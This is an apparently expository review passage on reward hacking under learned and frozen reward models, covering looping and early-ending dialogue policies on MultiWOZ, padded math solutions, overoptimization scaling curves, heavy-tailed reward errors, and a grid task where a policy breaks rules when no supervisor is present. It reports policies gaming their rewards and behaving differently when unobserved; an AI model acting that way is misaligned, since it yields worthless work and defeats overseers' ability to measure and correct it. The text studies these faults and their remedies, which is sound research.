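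To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5, so that every step gave a reward of 0.69. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose, the policy reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because it received reward for as long as it stayed upright. When a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

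Their fix is to also learn a reward for the state after the dialogue ends. If that state also earns 0.9 per step forever, every dialogue in the middle column of the table has a return of 90, whatever its length.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, named the two faults survival bias and termination bias. They also showed that a simple choice can cause survival bias. Suppose a policy can either finish now for a reward of R or alternate forever between a step worth 0 and a step worth R. Alternating has the higher discounted return when γ/(1 − γ²) exceeds 1, which is true for any discount factor γ above about 0.618.

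They compared several rewards on five small grid-world tasks. With −log(1 − D), the policy succeeded in 3% of trials on the easiest task and in none on the others. With log D, it always succeeded on the two tasks that could end only in success. On the three that could also end in failure, for example by opening the wrong door, it succeeded in 83% to 93% of trials. Kostrikov and colleagues' repair did worse on those three, succeeding in 26% to 76% of trials, because it gives good and bad endings the same reward.

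The best results, 91% to 97%, came from log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, but Jena and colleagues ran only three seeds per method, with 20 trials each. This reward penalizes bad steps only if the discriminator scores them below 0.5. A frozen discriminator that scores every human-like step 0.74 would give each one a reward of about 1.05, so a policy would still gain reward by looping through human-like steps.

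A designer can check a learning algorithm for these biases before training anything large. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a three-state task in two versions, one where every reward is +1 and one where every reward is −1. A biased algorithm does well on one version and badly on the other.

### Loop dialogues on MultiWOZ

Shimoyama and colleagues studied the problem in dialogue. They define a loop dialogue as one in which the same state and action occur more than once:

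(sₜ, aₜ) = (sₜ₊ₙ, aₜ₊ₙ) for some n > 0

In the paper's example, the user keeps asking for details of a restaurant, and the system keeps asking whether the user would like to try it. The state consists of the last user act, the last system act, the user's recorded wishes and the number of matches in the database. None of these changes during the loop, and the state doesn't count repetitions, so the reward model has to give the tenth repetition the same score as the first.

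They began with the reward estimator f from Takanobu and colleagues' GDPL, which normally trains in alternation with the policy. To remove the adversarial part, they dropped the policy's dialogues from the objective, which left

maximize E_human[f(s, a)]

This problem is ill-posed because the objective can grow without limit as f rises on the human pairs, and nothing in it lowers the score of any other pair. Wherever training stops, the human pairs probably all have high positive scores. GDPL's entropy term, −log π(a | s), is also never negative when the policy chooses among coded acts, so it adds a little more for each turn.

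The full GDPL objective is equivalent to

maximize Σ f(s, a) [p_human(s, a) − p_policy(s, a)]

The bracketed term is negative for any pair that the policy uses more often than people do. If a policy repeats one pair from turn 3 to turn 40, that pair makes up 38 of the dialogue's 40 steps. This is far above its share in human conversation, so the next reward update lowers the pair's score and the policy no longer gains by repeating it.

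Shimoyama and colleagues tested this on MultiWOZ with an agenda-based simulator. All the policies started from imitation learning and were then trained with PPO, in dialogues of at most 40 turns. None of the rewards included a separate bonus for success. Each method ran for 50 epochs with five random seeds, and each policy was evaluated on 1,000 dialogues after every epoch. A dialogue counted as a success if the bookings met all the user's constraints and the system had answered every request for information.

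Loop frequency and dialogue length both increased under the frozen reward trained only on human pairs. Both fell under the co-trained reward, and the success rate was higher.

### Ending by saying that nothing is available

After epoch 10, the co-trained policy developed the opposite fault and too often told users that nothing matched. The simulator ends the dialogue as soon as it receives this act, called "no-offer", so remaining questions went unanswered, remaining bookings went unmade, and the success rate fell. Similarly, Meta's assistant learned from users' heart reactions to overuse farewells, which also end conversations.

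When Shimoyama and colleagues removed the dialogues containing "no-offer" from the human data, the decline did not occur. They attribute the decline to mode collapse, but termination bias could also explain it. GDPL's scores have no lower limit, and if most of the policy's steps had negative scores, it could raise its total score by ending dialogues sooner. Kostrikov and colleagues saw robot policies end episodes early for this reason when the discriminator could easily recognize the policies' steps. The two frozen rewards in the dialogue experiment, which were designed or likely to be positive at most turns, never led to "no-offer" endings. This fits termination bias, but Shimoyama and colleagues don't report the sign of GDPL's scores, so it is unclear which explanation is correct.

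The simulator also makes the fault worse than it might be with people. A human traveller who hears that no cheap hotel is available will often ask about a more expensive one, and the conversation continues.

### A frozen reward with a penalty for repeats

Shimoyama and colleagues' own method trains the reward first and then freezes it. It uses noise-contrastive estimation, in which a model learns how common something is by telling real examples from random ones. For every human pair, the program draws ten random pairs, and the reward model estimates the probability that a given pair is human as

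exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + 10 p_noise(s, a))

The best f is the logarithm of the pair's frequency in human dialogue, so the scores can no longer rise without limit. The method also avoids summing exp f over all of the roughly 2⁷⁰⁰ possible pairs.

The policy's reward is then

r = f(s, a) − f_min − log π(a | s)

unless the pair has already occurred in the dialogue, in which case the reward is −30,000. Here f_min is the lowest score among 1,000 random pairs. Subtracting it keeps the ordinary rewards positive, which removes the incentive to end early. Positive rewards would normally encourage loops, but the penalty is so large that it amounts to a ban on repeating a pair.

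This policy rarely looped, never ended a dialogue with "no-offer", and had a higher success rate than either GDPL version. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the new objective and the penalty, because no run used only one of them. The random negatives alone probably did little to prevent loops. A question such as "Would you like to try this restaurant?" sounds human the first time, so a model that only distinguishes human pairs from random ones will score it highly every time it is repeated.

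### Freezing or missing negatives

A frozen reward can train a dialogue policy, despite the loops. The worst and the best of the three rewards were both frozen, and the worst had also learned from human pairs alone, with an objective that has no finite solution. Li, Lee and colleagues froze a discriminator trained with three kinds of negatives, and it helped their policies. Their log D reward penalized every turn, so looping lowered the total reward, and the bonus for success discouraged the policy from ending the dialogue early.

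Negative examples aren't enough by themselves, though. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models in mathematics with a fixed process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. The reward model had learned from both correct and incorrect steps, but the policy still learned to add needless steps, some consisting of a single word or an emoji. These steps got low scores, such as 0.12 or 0.20, but the scores were positive, so each step added to the return. One solution reached a return of 146, although a correct answer was worth only 5 points.

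Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one epoch, while training on correct answers alone raised it to 30.6%. Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two repairs. One subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. The other rewards the difference between the scores of neighboring steps, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up. With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, only 0.8 points higher than with correct answers alone, so the repairs mainly removed the harm.

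Later work on math problems confirmed that the way a program combines the scores can produce either fault. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) valued a solution by its worst step instead of the sum of its steps, so extra good steps could not raise its value. Training with the sum collapsed at training step 25, while training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. At training step 270, however, the policy began to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." The reward model scored each solution step without information about whether more would follow, and it did not penalize an opening pleasantry. Checking the final answer on about a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

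In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the same fixed reward model led the policy to write too many steps or too few, depending on how the reward was calculated. When part of the reward was the share of steps marked correct, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. When each step's reward was divided by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step.

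### Penalties for faults already known

The penalty for repeated states worked because Shimoyama and colleagues already knew that the policy would loop. It is also specific to coded dialogue acts. A language model's state is the whole conversation so far, which grows with every reply, so no state occurs twice and the penalty would never apply. A designer would instead have to decide how similar two replies must be to count as a repeat. Cheng and colleagues tried something like this by giving no reward to solutions that a program flagged as highly repetitive, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

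A ban can also forbid good replies. If a traveller asks for the address again, the right answer may be the one the system has already given. The ban also makes the reward depend on whether the pair has occurred before. The state doesn't record this, so the learner can't always predict when the penalty will apply.

Milder penalties may still be useful. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two copies of a small language-model agent that played the same training games, one with a penalty and one without. The penalized agent repeated fewer observations, succeeded more often and finished sooner, but each setting was run only once.

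Another approach is to write the penalties during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model fixed while training a policy for counseling conversations. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of replies and could add one penalty for a habit the reward model seemed to favor, such as starting with "Okay". After 200 steps, the policy scored 3.80 on a counseling benchmark, compared with 3.37 for a policy trained on the reward model alone.

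This method can find faults that nobody predicted, but only after they appear in the policy's replies. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs illustrating the faults they had found. A new policy trained on the retrained reward model exploited it too, mostly in different ways.

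## How a frozen reward stops tracking quality as the policy changes

Loops and early endings come from adding up rewards over many turns, but a frozen reward can also fail on a single reply. The reward is accurate on text like its training text, but training pushes the policy toward text that the reward scores highly, where overestimates are more common.

Suppose 1 reply in 100 is excellent. The reward model gives the top score to every excellent reply, but also to 1 in 100 of the others. It misjudges only about 1% of all replies, yet about half of those with the top score are not excellent. Training a policy to get the top score reinforces both kinds, and if the overrated replies are easier to write, the policy may end up writing little else.

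Optimization also changes what the reward model has to score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) reports that many reward models become less accurate when the subject, the difficulty of the questions or the format of the reasoning changes. Training a policy doesn't change the questions, but it can shift the subject or the format toward what the reward model scores highly.

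### Where the overestimates come from

Random error is the mildest cause. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a reward equal to a reply's true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, a reply with learned reward x has an expected quality of

x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and noise have equal variance, a reply that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The learned reward overstates the improvement, but expected quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain why a policy gets worse.

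A second cause is a feature that correlates with quality in the training text without producing it. Informative replies tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. The policy then writes longer replies that are no more informative, and quality stalls. Or longer replies may really be better up to a length that the training text never exceeded, and quality can fall once the policy goes past it. The farewells that P[Love] overrated are an example from dialogue. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning experiment in which a proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The policy's answers grew longer, and the correlation between the two rewards hovered around zero.

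The corpus may also contain no examples of a value that matters. For example, a user might ask the booking system who is staying in room 12. If nobody in the corpus asked such a question, the corpus has no examples of a clerk refusing to answer it, so a reward model that fits the corpus perfectly may still score naming the guest above refusing. More conversations of the same kind or a larger reward model wouldn't correct this, because the mistake causes no error on the data for training to reduce.

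### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Measuring the decline requires knowing the true quality of replies at many points in training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

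They measured how far a policy had moved by

d = √KL

where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one. The gold reward, set to zero for the initial policy, followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

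The second curve has slope a − b − b log d. With the illustrative values a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the slope is zero when log d = 1.5, so the true reward peaks at d = 4.48, or a KL of about 20. The reward falls back to zero when log d = 2.5, at a KL of about 148.

| KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

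At the bottom of the table, the policy is no better than it was before training. In the experiments, the learned reward kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so someone who watched only the reward would have thought the policy was steadily improving.

The peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves it from a KL of 20 to about 106. In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so the policy could move further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

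Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the difference between a and the slope of the learned reward mainly to noise, and b mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text. This is an interpretation of the fit, since the experiments didn't vary the two causes separately.

A stronger KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but at any given KL distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings. KL distance is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n to achieve the same gain.

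Because the gold reward was itself a model, the curves measure only the gap between a learned reward and the labels it was trained on. They leave out the gap between those labels and what people want, including every value missing from the labels.

### What later measurements changed

Later researchers found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a policy directly on preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model checks one by one. In a medical experiment, the score on a separate gold benchmark peaked at 31.2% around training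 step 240 and then declined, while the score on the training rubrics climbed to 72%.

For best-of-n and similar sampling methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives conditions under which the true reward can have only one turning point. Under those conditions, once the true reward starts to fall, drawing more samples will not raise it again.

Nobody has found a KL distance from the reference model that is safe in general. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and their gold rewards peaked at nearly the same KL. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, found that a model with 2.8 billion parameters severely overoptimized at distances where a smaller and a larger model did not. Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus does not pull the policy back towards the reference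 model.

The 2022 experiments left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true reward:

improvement ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among replies, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. The limit has two parts because either K or M can restrict how much the policy improves. A small K keeps the policy from concentrating on the best replies, even if the comparisons have identified them. If M is small, the comparisons provide information about only a few replies, and the expected maximum of m normally distributed values grows only like √(2 log m).

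Additional data therefore quickly become less valuable. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the part of the limit that depends on data by only 24%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data, since a larger budget only gives the policy more room to exploit errors. They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. The derivation assumes that the quality of each reply is independent of the others, which is a strong simplification for text.

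A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two stories. Some reasoned in writing before deciding, while others only named the winner. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on pairs of human-written stories. But when the judges supplied the training rewards, the ones that only named the winner led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

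In one of these runs, with judge and policy both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with the other judge peaked at 961, where ratings are calculated from pairwise wins and losses. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the worse result, and a smaller test with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Still, a judge's accuracy on human stories was a poor guide to its value on stories written by a policy trained to score well with it.

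### Low average error does not limit the loss

These experimental results have a theoretical explanation. A reward model's test error is an average over the test text, and the policy can shift toward producing text that has little weight in that average.

Suppose every reply has a true value between 0 and 1, and the reward model gets every value right except for replies that promise a discount that doesn't exist. It scores those replies 10, but their true value is 0. If they make up 1 in 10,000 replies in the corpus, the average error is 10/10,000, or 0.001, so the model would look excellent when tested on replies sampled from the corpus. A policy that maximizes the learned reward will promise the discount every time, and all its replies will have a true value of 0.

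As with the false booking confirmation, a KL penalty may be too weak to help. If β = 0.5 and the reference model promises the discount as often as the corpus does, a policy that always promises it receives a penalty of about 4.6 and a net reward of 5.4, while no honest policy can get more than 1.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough expected error guarantees a small loss after optimization, but that for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which the loss can be large. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the example, an average error below 0.00001 would be enough, because the error on the discount replies could then be at most 0.1. But most replies to a prompt have probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so this kind of guarantee would require an accuracy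 that no reward model could reach.

A useful bound has to limit the largest error, as the one in *Beyond Imitation* does, rather than the average. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives a similar bound for discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, errors of up to 0.1 per step can add up to about 1.6 over 30 steps. Nobody can measure the largest error over all possible conversations, so the bound is mainly useful for explaining what a good test score doesn't measure.

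Another remedy is to make the learned reward pessimistic by lowering it wherever the data are sparse. Aouad and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward can succeed where one trained on an ordinary fitted reward fails. The result holds only if the data cover the replies that matter, which recorded conversations often don't.

### Errors with heavy tails

The discount reply was overrated by a fixed amount, so a large enough β would have stopped the policy from using it. If the errors have no limit, the policy can gain much more reward from them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. It proves that a policy can then reach any average reward, however high, while its KL from the reference model stays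 arbitrarily close to zero.

A policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the reference model by exploiting the reward very rarely. Suppose that under the reference model, the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², so it exceeds a million once in a trillion replies. A policy that writes such a reply once in 100,000 conversations adds at least 10 points to its average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. It behaves exactly like the reference model in the other 99,999 conversations, so if the enormous scores are errors, its true quality has not improved.

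This can't happen with a light-tailed reward. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of K can raise the average reward by at most √(2K). The same KL of 0.00015 can raise it by at most 0.02 points, and a gain of 10 points needs a KL of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. They acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. A reward model that overrates length makes errors that depend on the reply, and its error on the hotel system's invented discount coincides with low quality.

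A 2024 study tested two reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. A direct search for strings with extreme scores found little. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the overoptimization measured so far.

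A designer can rule them out by giving the reward an upper limit, which P[Love] and a discriminator's output D already have. A limit doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation, since the discount reply exploited the reward without ever scoring more than 10.

### A calibrated judge that held for 100 steps

Some frozen rewards keep tracking quality. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy of 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a judge of about 26 billion parameters. The judge estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. Before freezing the judge, they calibrated it by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, so that about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 should be correct.

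The policy wrote 25,600 solutions over 100 training steps. The problems had known answers, so Agnihotri and Kapoor could compare the average reward with true accuracy throughout. The reward was slightly too strict, staying 0.04 to 0.06 below accuracy, but the gap did not grow and they found no reward hacking.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
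| Same language model and calibration, with probabilities read from next-word predictions | 75.5% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Reference answers | 76.9% |

The judge in the third row was calibrated with the same two-parameter fit on the same labeled answers, but its calibration error during training was about twice as large (0.141 against 0.074), and its scores stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below true accuracy. Neither trained policy exploited its judge, and the difference between the two policies was within the margin of error. The experiment shows that a frozen judge can stay accurate for 100 steps, but because both judges were calibrated, it doesn't show whether an uncalibrated one would have failed.

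A second experiment used only the 1,758 training problems that the policy had mostly failed, and the judge now also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error. The reward was less accurate because these problems were harder, even before the policy had learned to exploit it. The judge was overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. After 50 steps, the policy scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on reference answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%.

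### Freezing in control tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested a frozen reward in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, none of which involved language. Each task had a flaw that rewarded the wrong behavior, such as a button that gave a robot arm 50 points. Before the policy learns from new experience, their method predicts how the policy would develop with and without that experience, scores both versions with the current reward model and value function, and discards the experience if it would lower the score.

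In a comparison without the check, the reward model was frozen after an initial period in which the learner had not exploited the flaw, and the policy continued to learn from the frozen model's scores. In five of the seven tasks, it did as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Freezing helped here because a reward model that kept learning from the observed rewards would also have learned to reward exploiting the flaw.

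The clearest failure came in a task called Absent Supervisor. The shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden square, and the learner loses points for using it only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present in the initial data but absent half the time afterwards. The frozen reward model had no training examples without a supervisor and scored those cases inaccurately. Nine of ten policies did worse than the worst policy trained on the true reward. With the check in place, the policies did as well as those trained on the true reward.

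In a second task, a bucket made every tomato look watered, and the policy trained on the frozen reward learned to use it. The comparison with the full method is unfair here, because the check had access to a model of the world that the bucket didn't affect. On a simulated four-legged robot, freezing worked on average, but one policy in ten exploited errors in the reward model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. An average over a few runs can easily hide such a case.

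### Why some runs hold and others fail

These results differ in training time. The calibrated judge was used for only 100 training steps, while the medical rubrics stopped tracking quality at about step 240. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, but if quality rises before it falls, a short run may end before the peak. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy was still improving when they stopped training.

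Whether a policy learns to exploit its reward depends on more than the number of training steps. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which models could earn rewards for code by exploiting loopholes in the tests, rather than flaws in a learned reward. Models that used the loopholes more often at the start did not always adopt them sooner. The time until half of the answers exploited a loophole also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems, and the number of answers sampled for each problem. So if a model doesn't exploit its reward under one set of training settings, that is weak evidence that it won't under another.

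The strength of the policy relative to the reward model probably matters too. The calibrated judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, and its developers acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. With judges that only named a winner, Raychev and colleagues found that the stories kept improving as the judge grew, even when it was larger than the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw little difference between their two policy sizes, but cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

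Data coverage best explains the results on the control tasks. Freezing the reward worked when the early data already showed what the true reward depended on, and failed in Absent Supervisor, where the early data did not show this. A dialogue corpus has similar gaps whenever the policy reaches a situation that no clerk in the corpus faced, such as a full hotel or a question about another guest.

When a program can check answers, developers can detect when a learned reward fails, although the checks don't make the reward more accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward, a fixed formula rather than a learned model, gave partial credit for words that overlapped with the right answer. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers could see the decline because they also counted exact matches. Open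 conversation has no such count, so the nearest substitute is to have people rate a sample of the current policy's replies. Ratings of older replies can't reveal errors that the policy has only just started making.

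## Reusing a frozen reward for new policies, and when to update it

A learned reward that has trained one policy well may fail to train another. When a reward model and a policy are trained together, the reward only has to correct the mistakes that policy makes during training. A new policy makes different mistakes, and the reward model may have no basis for scoring them. Developers can test this by freezing the reward, training a new policy on it, and evaluating that policy with a measure not used in training.

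### Newcomers on a frozen reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose true reward is for running fast with little effort. The original policy trained on a learned reward model and never received the true reward. To train the reward model, a program compared pairs of 50-step clips from the policy's own runs and usually picked the one with the higher true reward. The reward model learned from 2,000 of these comparisons, and its training alternated with the policy's. McKinney and colleagues then froze the reward model and used the same learning algorithm to train new policies on it from random starting parameters.

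The researchers varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, for a total of 50. If only one of the five policies trained on a reward fails, the cause may be chance in that training run, but if all five fail, the reward is probably at fault.

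More practice raised the original policy's true return but lowered that of the new policies. A developer who checked only the original policy would therefore have picked the reward that was worst for reuse.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that narrow data caused this. After long training, the original policy ran well most of the time, so nearly all of the clips showed good running. With less training, the clips ranged from poor to good. A new policy starts out flailing, and a reward model trained mostly on good running may guide it poorly. In a small grid world with a single goal, however, training the original policy for longer did not harm new policies.

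In a larger grid, the learner earned its true reward by staying in one of two rooms. The original policy rarely left that room, so the comparisons included little data from the other one, and the reward model gave some of the other room's cells high scores for no reason. McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies directly from the frozen reward, so any cell it badly overrated was certain to affect them. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero.

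Averaging five reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons, removed these failures. Every new policy then did at least as well as its original counterpart. Averaging hardly changed how the original policies performed, so the benefit was visible only after retraining.

### Rewards learned across many beginners

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, had more success in other grid worlds. They extended the 2018 method, which tunes an intrinsic reward to increase a separate task return but paired each reward with one policy. In the new version, the same reward model trained a series of policies. Each policy started from random parameters and learned from the intrinsic reward over many episodes before a new policy replaced it. Updates to the reward model aimed to raise the task return over a policy's whole period of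 learning.

In one of these worlds, a learner could walk to any of three objects. Object B was never worth visiting, C always was, and A could be better or worse than either, depending on values redrawn for each new learner. The finished reward encouraged learners to try A and C and then keep returning to the better one.

Zheng and colleagues then changed the learners by reversing the movement actions (so that "left" moved right), adding diagonal moves, or replacing the learning algorithm with Q-learning. The reward remained useful in every case. Policies copied from earlier training did badly when the moves were reversed, and there was no clear way to use them with extra moves or another algorithm. When nothing had changed, the best copied policy beat new policies trained on the reward because it could already navigate.

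Zheng and colleagues judged their reward by how well untrained policies learned from it, so it had to help those policies learn, whereas the HalfCheetah reward only had to fit comparisons from one improving policy. Zheng and colleagues also tuned the reward using a true task return, and their reward model took each learner's task rewards so far as input, but open conversation provides neither signal.

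Their reward also scored where a learner ended up rather than which action it took. If an object lies to the left, a reward for choosing "left" misleads a learner whose moves are reversed, but a reward for reaching the object still works. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) had a similar aim. According to McKinney and colleagues, it learns rewards that depend only on the state, separates them from the environment's dynamics, and transfers them to new agents and environments.

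In a dialogue, the user is part of the environment, so a new group of users changes the dynamics. Suppose a reward gives points for asking how many nights the traveller wants. If the new users state their dates at once, the policy still earns points for asking a needless question. A reward for knowing the number of nights would still work for them. The distinction between rewarding an action and rewarding a state is less clear for a language model, because the state is the text so far, which includes every word the policy has chosen.

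### Retraining tests on language models

All of these results come from control tasks and grid worlds. A frozen reward may be easier to reuse with language models, because a new language policy usually starts from a model that already imitates human text, not from random parameters, and so doesn't go through an early stage of random behavior.

Two earlier results are relevant to reuse, though neither tests it fully. Li, Lee and colleagues' discriminator learned from other domains and then helped in the hotel domain. The R-AIRL reward could rank solutions, but only those from the policy it had trained with.

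Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, came closer to a retraining test. They trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on each of five known reward models. For each one, they then reconstructed a reward from replies alone, as if the original were unknown. The reconstruction compares one reply y⁺ from the trained policy with four replies yⱼ from the model before training, and minimizes

L = −log [exp R(x, y⁺) / (exp R(x, y⁺) + Σⱼ exp R(x, yⱼ))]

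Beigi and colleagues reconstructed a reward by training a discriminator with the first policy's replies in place of human ones. They then used this reward to train a fresh copy of the starting model with the same PPO settings. GPT-4 preferred the new policy to the first policy in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% means no difference. In a comparison of methods, the starting model scored 2.15 under the known reward, the first policy 4.55, the new policy 4.41, and a model that imitated the first policy's replies 3.78.

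The test was easy because the new policy started from the same model that had supplied the yⱼ, so the reward had learned from text similar to the new policy's output at both the start and the expected end of its training. The test also measured resemblance to the first policy, so if that policy had learned to pad its replies, a new policy that did the same would have counted as a success.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) were studying something else in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, but their experiment amounts to another retraining test. They repeated the cycle of labeling, reward learning and policy training four times with small models. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better reply in each pair, and a new reward model learned from these choices.

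In one version, the reward model learned only from the latest policy's replies and was then used to train a fresh copy of the imitation-trained model. As with HalfCheetah, most of the comparisons came from a policy that had already improved, but here the new policies did well. Policies trained in the first round had negative gold scores once their KL distance from the starting model exceeded about 200, while new policies trained in the fourth round still had positive scores. This version had only four runs, half as many as the others.

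The HalfCheetah failure did not recur in the two most similar language-model experiments, probably because the new policies started from a competent model. But neither experiment reused a reward with a different base model or learning algorithm, and doing so is among the main reasons to keep a frozen reward.

### Refreshing the reward with new labels

When a policy's replies have drifted too far from the text its reward model was trained on, developers can refit the reward model to the policy's current replies. The most direct way is to have people compare new replies, a role the gold model filled in Wolf and colleagues' work. Each round requires more labels, but they cover the kind of text the policy now writes.

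Wolf and colleagues tried several ways of using the labels, and fitting the reward model to the labels from every round worked best, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200. Using only the latest round's labels was somewhat worse but still a large improvement over the first round. Both rounds used the same amount of data, so the improvement can't be due to extra labels alone. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained even after four.

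When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of starting again, it overoptimized early and never recovered, even with a better reward. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this partly to the policy's replies becoming less varied, which leaves too few different replies for further training to select from. Developers who plan to update a reward therefore have reason to keep earlier copies of the policy.

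### Refreshing it without new labels

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) compared fixed and updated rewards that used the same labels. They observed that because a reward model has limited capacity, one fitted to the replies of the first policy, π₁, is generally not the best fit for the current policy's replies, even with unlimited data.

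Their method refits the reward model to the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy π is likely to write:

w = [π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x)] / [π₁(y⁺ | x) π₁(y⁻ | x)]

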